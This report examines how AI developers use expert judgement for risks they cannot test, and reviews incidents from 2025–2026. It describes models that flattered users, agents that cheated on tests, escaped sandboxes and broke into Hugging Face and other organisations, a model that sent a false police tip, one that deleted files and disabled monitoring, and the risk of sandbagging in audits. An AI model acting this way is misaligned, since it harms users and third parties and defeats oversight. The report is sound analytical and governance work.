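Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers alone. A coordinator then shows everyone the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A panel may also converge because people in the minority get tired of explaining themselves.

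Delphi panels usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke instead gives more weight to those who have shown that they can estimate well. Each expert answers a set of "seed" questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers. For every question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke then multiplies two scores:

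weight = calibration × informativeness

Calibration measures how well the true answers fit the expert's ranges, and informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. Suppose the truth falls inside an expert's 90% range on only five of ten questions. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about one time in 600, so this expert gets almost no weight. Giving very wide ranges doesn't raise an expert's weight much, because they score poorly on informativeness. In later checks on questions held back from the weighting, Cooke's weights usually did better than equal weights.

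The method is hard to apply to an untested category because nobody has good seed questions. For the risk that a model undermines its safeguards, the organisers could ask experts how often earlier models escaped a monitor in published experiments. Their answers would expose overconfidence, but an expert who knows those experiments well may be no better than anyone else at predicting sabotage in real use.

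### How the combining rule changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the chance of a harm at 1%, 5% and 20%. Their average is 8.7%. Another common rule is to convert each estimate to odds and take the geometric mean. The odds are 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25, and the cube root of their product is 0.051. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.051 ÷ 1.051, or 4.9%. A developer that adds a safeguard whenever the risk exceeds 5% would add it if it used the average, but not if it used the geometric mean of the odds.

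The rules also react differently to an extreme answer:

| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 20% | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 20% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 8.5% |

A single very confident optimist can cut the geometric mean of the experts' odds by more than three quarters while hardly changing the average, which is more sensitive to the most worried expert. The average is the right choice if the experts hold rival theories that are equally likely to be correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if they are all making noisy estimates from the same evidence, and it has tended to do better on forecasting platforms, where most questions concern ordinary events. A developer should at least choose which method to use before it sees the experts' answers.

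### Anthropic's staff surveys

Until early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its automated tasks could no longer easily rule this out, so it also began to depend on the judgement of staff who used the model.

| Model | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
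| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of the coding tool Claude Code | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | None thought it had crossed the threshold. Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 technical staff, chosen to include more than the heaviest users | Could better tools make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? | 11 said this was unlikely, 3 likely, and 2 that it was already possible. |
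| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 participants | Is it such a replacement now, or would it be after three months' work on tools? | One said it already was, and 4 gave it a 50% chance. |

The survey on Opus 4.5 was the most careful of the three. Participants each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and kept notes. Anthropic also decided in advance that it would rule out the model having reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. This rule was lenient, since eight of the 18 could have answered yes about replacement without changing the outcome.

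For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such rule, although the survey mattered more because the model had passed most of the automated tests. In one test, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and a speedup of 300 times represented about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it counted the final result as zero out of 16. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

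A Delphi panel also lets people revise their answers, but everyone gets the same information and nobody knows who said what. Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers suggested danger, so corrections could only lower the number of such answers. Some of the five had given inconsistent answers, which was a good reason to ask them again, but the company could have asked the other 11 as well.

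One of the more serious criticisms of the survey in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was that the lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%. In the earlier example of a release rule, the developer needed to believe that the chance of danger was at most about 1%. This survey couldn't have supported that belief even if everyone had chosen the lowest answer. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

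METR also doubted that employees can judge how much AI helps them, partly because of its own randomised trial, published in July 2025. The 16 experienced developers in that trial thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The staff who used Opus 4.6 estimated productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between jobs, but nobody checked the estimates against a measurement.

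The wording may have influenced people too. The survey's introduction described it as a main input to the decision, and a table containing the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. In its original review, METR (2026) had also objected that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people contacted had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold.

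METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on people having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. This is a rare case where later events provided some check on a staff judgement, and they supported the 11 people who had said "unlikely". The conclusion depended heavily on evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

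### The sabotage report and later system cards

Anthropic supplemented the survey with a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, published on 10 February 2026. Anthropic wrote the same day that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the threshold. The report assessed whether the model might tamper with the company's systems or decisions in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. This made the dispute about replacing researchers less important, because Anthropic had to address the resulting danger either way.

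The report still relied on judgement, but about a different question. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous, coherent goals and that it was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. Both beliefs are hard to confirm with a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought the system for making release decisions had broken down and that the company was relying on "vibes". He also thought every other developer's system was worse.

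By April 2026, the survey had a smaller role. Anthropic suspected that fewer participants would give positive answers about Mythos Preview if it discussed their answers with them, but this time it didn't do so. The question also no longer matched the threshold. Since the policy rewrite in February, the threshold had concerned replacing the company's entire research staff or dramatically speeding up AI progress. The decision rested mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic called this judgement informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders.

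The cards for Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September report no staff survey, but Anthropic still says the most important reason for its verdict is its daily experience of using the models. For Mythos 5, it supported this with mistakes from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of those uses, for example, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. The examples help readers understand the verdict, but without a count of similar mistakes by human researchers, they can't show how far the model was from replacing a researcher. Anthropic also had internal measures, including estimates of productivity, but did not publish most of these measures, citing competition. Employees' estimates may therefore still influence the decision without outsiders being able to examine them.

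For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could partly replace this judgement with a test called CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. The 85% is still an expert's guess, but other people can check the scores and argue about the cut-off.

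Judgement also sets the cut-off for many ordinary tests. In a trial of laboratory plans for making a virus, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect the conclusion about that model. But if a group using a later model averaged three, the result would count as a warning under the old cut-off and not under the new one.

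### The record of forecasts about AI and biology

Specialists have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 specialists in various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The institute later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had expected to happen in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

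The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups on the short-term questions that it could check. The groups disagreed much more about distant catastrophes. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, even after months of discussion. Accuracy on the short-term questions also didn't predict how worried people were about the long term, so readers can't use it to decide which group to believe.

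Another study by the institute, published in 2025, was closer to the decisions developers face. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics caused by people. The median specialist put the annual chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48% on a hard version of the test, according to Anthropic, while the average expert scored 22%.

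The specialists were wrong about something they could have measured at the time, and their error would have made a developer too relaxed. This suggests that developers should test whatever they can and ask experts to estimate only what nobody can test. The specialists' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% may still be right, because an expert on epidemics can misjudge how fast AI is advancing.

### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

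Some researchers combine expert judgement with measurement by asking experts what a test score means for the real world. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) did this in a workshop with participants from organisations such as the French research institute Inria and the technology company Cisco. The experts used results from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario, so that a future model's score would suggest a level of risk. The researchers called it a preliminary demonstration and suggested more participants and more time for discussion.

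*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea to a whole scenario. The researchers divide the path to harm into parameters, such as how many attackers try and how often they succeed. For each parameter, they choose benchmark tasks at five levels of difficulty, and experts estimate the parameter's value, with a range, for a model that can manage each level. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, then estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set of estimates.

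This takes a lot of work. A scenario with 20 parameters needs 100 estimates in each round, and the researchers spread the rounds over a longer period to make the work manageable. Small errors can also multiply. If the risk is the product of six estimates and the panel makes each one 50% too high, the result is more than 11 times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but a panel that generally underestimates AI will probably make most of its errors in the same direction.

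The method suits a risk such as cyberattack, where a test exists but its score is hard to interpret. For a risk with no test, the experts would have no score to start from. A developer could use a stand-in, such as measuring how well a model hides a fault in a program to indicate how well it could undermine safeguards. The experts would then have to judge how closely the stand-in relates to the harm, as well as how likely the harm is.

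### Objections to relying on experts

Employees have an interest in releasing the model, since many own shares and few want to be the person who delayed a product. Outsiders have less reason to give a low estimate of the risk but usually know less about the model. Anthropic faced a similar choice among its own staff, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. A developer could ask both groups and publish their answers separately. Finding enough people to survey is less of a problem. The Decoder reported that 130 employees took part in another Anthropic survey in March 2026. Their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high.

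A larger panel won't help much if its members make the same mistakes. The correction for similar test prompts also works for experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 16 experts are worth:

16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 independent ones

A hundred experts whose errors are this correlated provide only as much information as 2.0 independent experts. Adding people with different training and sources of information would help more than adding people from the same team. Weighting experts by their scores on seed questions, as Cooke's method does, doesn't solve this problem, because they can all score well and still overlook the same route to a disaster.

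Rare events also give experts little chance to learn. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1.5% and another puts it at 0.3%. A year without a catastrophe is only slightly more likely if the second expert is right, so it would take about 190 such years to shift the odds tenfold in the second expert's favour. Nobody forecasting engineered epidemics gets the daily feedback that makes weather forecasters well calibrated.

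Defenders of elicitation reply that a developer makes a judgement about the risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the judgement down. Others can challenge a recorded estimate, as Collman and colleagues argued. METR could question the follow-up conversations in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had published the original answers, 11, 3 and 2. If the company had reported only that its staff did not consider the model a replacement, outsiders would not have known that nearly a third of those surveyed had at first said otherwise. A verdict based on one officer's impressions would be much harder to criticise in this way.

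This reply is a convincing argument for publishing estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. A developer should therefore publish every expert's answer and reasons along with the combined figure. It can then ask the panel related questions whose answers will be known within months, such as whether staff will catch an agent disabling a monitor before the end of the year. Comparing the experts' answers with what happens would show which of them are overconfident, even if the main question stays open.

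Publishing the individual answers also shows when a panel can't support a decision. If the developer's rule allows release only when the chance of danger is below 1%, and the experts' answers range from 0.1% to 20%, a combined figure below 1% would depend more on the formula used to combine the answers than on any agreement among the experts.

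## Cases where a known but untested risk caused an incident

Some of OpenAI's experts had doubts about a new version of ChatGPT before its release in April 2025. OpenAI launched it anyway, and the chatbot began to flatter people and encourage rash decisions. This is the clearest case of a developer naming a risk, failing to test for it and then causing the harm. In some later incidents that look similar, the developers' own documents show that they had tested for at least part of the risk.

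### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. OpenAI knew about this risk. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and its staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Researchers had also published test sets for sycophancy, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two of them. But OpenAI later admitted that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy".

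OpenAI's release process did not include the test, although public test sets existed. Those might not have been enough, because they mostly check whether a model adopts an opinion that the user has stated. The faulty version of the model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem came from changes in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and tried to improve the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early explanation was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

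Before the launch, the new version generally did well on fixed tests of its behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, but sycophancy could cause harm without one. Nobody had asked the experts who tried the model by hand to look for sycophancy. Some of them worried more about a change in its tone and style, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

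The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings in training and looked at the same kind of ratings in the trial, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the testers' vague unease.

The release started on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began moving users back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

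In one conversation that users reported, a person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them. Georgetown Law's brief also cites a *New York Times* investigation into people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. The brief gives no dates for those conversations, and some may have involved other versions of the model.

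OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the checks before each launch, and promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release. It had mostly used its existing tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, so even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the April update under the old rules. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish the known limitations of small updates. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

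Three months later, a Georgetown Law brief found that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. It also cited departures among OpenAI's safety staff and a report that the company had cut safety testing time. Either may have contributed, but OpenAI's account suggests that the testers' doubts did reach the decision-makers. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate those doubts.

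### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In the same explanation, OpenAI also said that some of its researchers had been studying emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on a chatbot for support, but that their work was not yet part of the release process. It added that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and had been less common a year earlier.

This harm is harder to trace than the harm from the April update because it builds up over months and no single version causes it. OpenAI therefore had no faulty update to withdraw. One man in the *New York Times* investigation had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He formed a romantic attachment to ChatGPT, behaved more and more erratically, and died after charging at police officers with a knife. Nobody can tell from one case what would have happened without the chatbot.

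The dispute has since moved to the courts. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June, and that it also faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people. The allegations are unproven, but the suits could bring out internal documents showing what OpenAI knew about the risk and when.

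OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes tests that use long conversations in which a simulated user responds to the model, so the exchange can go wrong gradually. A grader checks every reply, whereas OpenAI's standard tests check only the last one. OpenAI developed this method partly because its models had begun to do too well on earlier tests, so the first tests must have come some time before. OpenAI added its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18 in an August update, almost four years after it launched ChatGPT.

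These tests measure whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules, but not whether users become dependent. A kind, sensible reply would pass even if it was the three-hundredth a lonely person had received that month. To measure dependence, OpenAI would have to follow real users over time.

Testing for a risk also doesn't eliminate the harm. OpenAI used old conversations to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave after release. It estimated that about 0.02% of replies would break its mental health rules, down from 0.03% for the previous model. If a product sent 10 million replies a day, about 2,000 of them would still break the rules.

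### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as Research Categories for more than a year when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, the agents escaped their isolated environment, communicated with one another without permission, and entered outside companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes attempts to cheat on the tests as a primary cause.

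OpenAI had tested for part of this. The GPT-5.6 card reported that Sol could find security flaws but could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI had also simulated coding work inside the company and found that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to do things a user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring. Two days after OpenAI published the card, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

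An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, so the system card wasn't necessarily wrong about Sol. Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some private test data to a public page. A system card covers only the models a company releases, and the research model was never meant for release.

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble long before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission.
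- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing.
- On 11 July, agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.
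- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sign, and eight days from the break-in, to realise what was happening. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI needed a rule about who had to be told of such behaviour and who could stop a run, because a better test of the model would not have prevented the delay.

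Outsiders can check only some of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Most public information about the missed signs in May and June comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI later built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but it also means that tests of the finished product could have missed the danger inside the company.

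The investigation also showed that such a test needs tasks the models can't solve, and more than one run. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept trying riskier methods, so an evaluation with only solvable tasks would probably have missed much of the behaviour. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, so a single well-behaved run would have been weak evidence of safety.

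OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That comparison is generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, and staff had let the test continue after the alert in June. The more important change may be a new rule that staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

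### Unauthorised actions by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six of those runs, according to Virtualization Review (2026), and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

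In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found that some other tests had also had internet access, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, that the earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

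Finding all four again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. By the exact version of the rule of three, a search that misses 53% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had described both faults in earlier system cards. There had also been a more direct sign. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that an early version of Mythos got out of a test environment and emailed the researcher in charge. The model then went beyond its instructions and posted on public websites about what it had done.

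Anthropic had also tested part of this risk category. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, lists tests of destructive actions and monitoring for attempts to get around restrictions. But nobody had properly checked that the test environment was disconnected from the internet, which is much simpler to test than a model's character.

Drawing on incidents like these, Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that many of the most serious failures come from permissions and configuration, and that a mediocre model with wide access can be more dangerous than a strong one with tightly restricted access. This explains well why the break-ins could do damage, but it explains less about why the models attacked real companies at all. It also doesn't apply to the flattering version of ChatGPT, which needed no special access to give bad advice.

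Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers a milder group of cases. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved.

In the best-known of these cases, a small harm went unnoticed for 72 days. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached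 a detective.

Anthropic's instructions to Haiku 4.5 ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid it to submit forms in general. The Mythos Preview card describes monitoring for a related behaviour in a different model, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic had tested Haiku 4.5 for anything like this. Apparently nobody had considered police websites, where the harm would have been easy to foresee.

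### Files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

Developers began to complain in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes separate reports from three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the model had finished the task. Nobody had confirmed a common fault by then. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, repeats press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation.

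OpenAI had tested for this risk by measuring whether the model could complete a task without overwriting a user's data. Sol scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites, but the two models were equal when the score also counted success at the task. OpenAI had added instructions to be extra careful for earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them.

The more important warning came from OpenAI's own use of the model. An employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it cleared three others without asking. It later wrote that someone's unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI published this example in the system card and advised people to supervise the model during long coding tasks. OpenAI had already warned in a preview card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

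If the developers' reports are accurate, a new test alone would not have prevented their losses. OpenAI already knew that this kind of behaviour had become more common, and released the model because it judged the absolute rate to be low. Many developers would not have read section 7 of a system card before giving the model access to their files.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Had the developer named the risk? | Had it tested for the risk? | First signs | How the harm came to light | Time to correct or discover | Later test |
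|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by ChatGPT, April 2025 | Yes | Not before launches | Expert testers, before release | Early use and user feedback | About five days from first release to full rollback | OpenAI began adding one |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Yes | Not before launches, as of May 2025 | Unclear | Users' accounts and press investigations | No single correction | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Yes, in related Research Categories | Partly | An internal team in late May, then an alert in June | A security alert on 19 July | Eight days from break-in to discovery | Yes |
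| Claude's four break-ins, 2026 | Yes, in earlier system cards | Partly | An earlier escape during testing | Anthropic's review of its records | Up to about seven months to discover | No specific test reported |
| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | Only related behaviour | Unclear for this model | None known | Anthropic's own investigation | 72 days to discover | No specific test reported |
| Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI staff, before release | Complaints from developers | No fix reported by mid-July | A test already existed |

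Only the first two cases in this table fit well with the idea that missing tests cause incidents, and the last one contradicts it. The table also includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often an untested risk turns out to be harmless.

Finding out whether untested risk categories are more dangerous requires comparing the share of untested categories that led to harm with the share of tested ones that did. Suppose two categories in each group are known to have led to harm. If developers have 20 tested categories and 5 untested ones, the shares are 10% for tested and 40% for untested, so untested categories look four times as dangerous. If they have 10 tested and 40 untested, the shares are 20% and 5%, and the conclusion reverses. There is no agreed list of categories, so nobody can calculate the actual shares.

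Some untested risks have caused no known harm. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a Research Category in 2025, and no public report has linked an AI model to an attack of that kind. The models may not be able to help much, safeguards may have worked, or few people may have tried. Some tested risks had also caused no known harm when researchers published the tests. One is agentic misalignment, in which a model working for a company acts against the company's interests, for example by leaking secrets to a competitor. Anthropic provoked this behaviour in experiments but had seen no evidence of it in real use.

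The known incidents are also a poor sample of all the incidents that have happened. Anthropic looked for its break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one, so they might otherwise have stayed unknown. A company that doesn't search its records, or doesn't publish what it finds, will have a cleaner public record than Anthropic. Harms in untested categories are probably easier to miss, because nobody has set up monitoring for them. But people investigating an accident can nearly always name a test that would have helped, which makes missing tests look more important than they were.

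Even when a developer publishes the number of test runs, the incident rate may not apply anywhere else. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The second rate is about 5,000 times the first, but neither is a general rate at which Claude misbehaves. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, while many of the runs in Anthropic's review probably never reached the internet. The institute's count also included actions less serious than a break-in.

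In at least four of the six cases, somebody saw a warning sign before the harm: the flattery, both sets of break-ins and the deleted files. The developer had some information in all four, but the testers' unease didn't outweigh good ratings, the alert in June didn't stop the test, and OpenAI published the warning about Sol but still released the model.

Nobody has counted how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be sound. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about all of those and about 40% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a serious fault only from 5% to about 12%, so a developer that cancelled every update its testers disliked would cancel many good ones. Delaying an update for a few days while somebody reads more conversations does far less harm than cancelling it, and at 12% the delay would usually be worth it.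 OpenAI could have delayed its April 2025 update this way without a test for sycophancy.

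## What auditors and laws require when no test exists

In most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026, the developer alone decided whether its evidence was good enough. Auditors and regulators could share that decision, but what they can do about an untested risk depends on who has the burden of proof. A missing test counts against the developer if the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, but protects it if a regulator must show that the model is dangerous.

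### Three ways to word an audit opinion

Financial auditors also sometimes lack evidence, for example when a fire has destroyed a client's records. Under the international auditing standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about something important has to judge how much of the accounts the gap could affect. If the gap is confined to one part, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give an opinion. The auditor and the client can also agree on a narrower job from the start.

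An AI auditor could do the same. Suppose a developer claims that all severe risks from its model are acceptably low, and has good tests for biological and cyber risk but none for manipulation. An opinion with a limited scope might read:

> We examined the developer's claims about biological and cyber risk, and the evidence supports them. We did not examine manipulation, and this opinion does not cover it.

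This is accurate, but the developer pays for the audit and can negotiate its scope, and many people will hear only that the model passed. Accounting standards limit this problem by requiring auditors to refuse most jobs where the client's restrictions would prevent them from giving an opinion. AI auditors have no such binding rule.

A qualified opinion covers the developer's whole claim:

> In our opinion, the evidence supports the claim that the model's severe risks are acceptably low, except for manipulation. The developer has no test for manipulation, and we found no other evidence strong enough to judge that risk.

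This is more useful, because the auditor has looked for other evidence and the exception appears in the same sentence as the approval.

If the developer can't tell whether its model is sandbagging, the auditor should probably decline:

> We give no opinion on the developer's claim. We could not establish whether the model deliberately does badly on tests. If it does, the results for biological and cyber risk may also be wrong.

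A gap in testing can also be too large for a qualified opinion, even when the other results are sound. Suppose the developer's limit for all severe risks together is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the auditor can't rule out a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk from manipulation alone. The risk left out of the approval could then be ten times the whole limit, so approving everything else would mean very little.

The wording of the developer's claim matters as much as the wording of the auditor's opinion. If the developer claims only that it followed its own safety framework, and the framework doesn't mention manipulation, an auditor can correctly approve the claim without qualification. But if the developer claims to have *shown* that every severe risk is low, the auditor knows the claim is false and should say so.

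### Levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy head, now runs an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from AAL-1, in which auditors examine a system for a limited time, to AAL-4, in which they check it continuously, using methods that should work even if someone tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general. This is a modest demand, since The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AAL-1 as roughly current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models.

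Deception gets so much attention because of the "Volkswagen problem", as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called it in an interview for Lawfare. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. An AI company could similarly prepare a model to behave better during audits, and a model that recognises tests might do so without the company's help.

A higher level of audit makes the auditor more certain of the facts, but it doesn't supply a missing test. An auditor could complete the most thorough level and still have to decline to give an opinion.

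But better access can produce other evidence. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. In an untested category, what such an audit finds may be the best evidence available. An auditor with that access to OpenAI in June 2026 might have learned that one team had already seen agents communicating without permission. An auditor who examined only the finished models would have been unlikely to find this out.

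### Whether companies act on outside findings

An audit reduces risk only if the company acts on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt so far to check whether companies do. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

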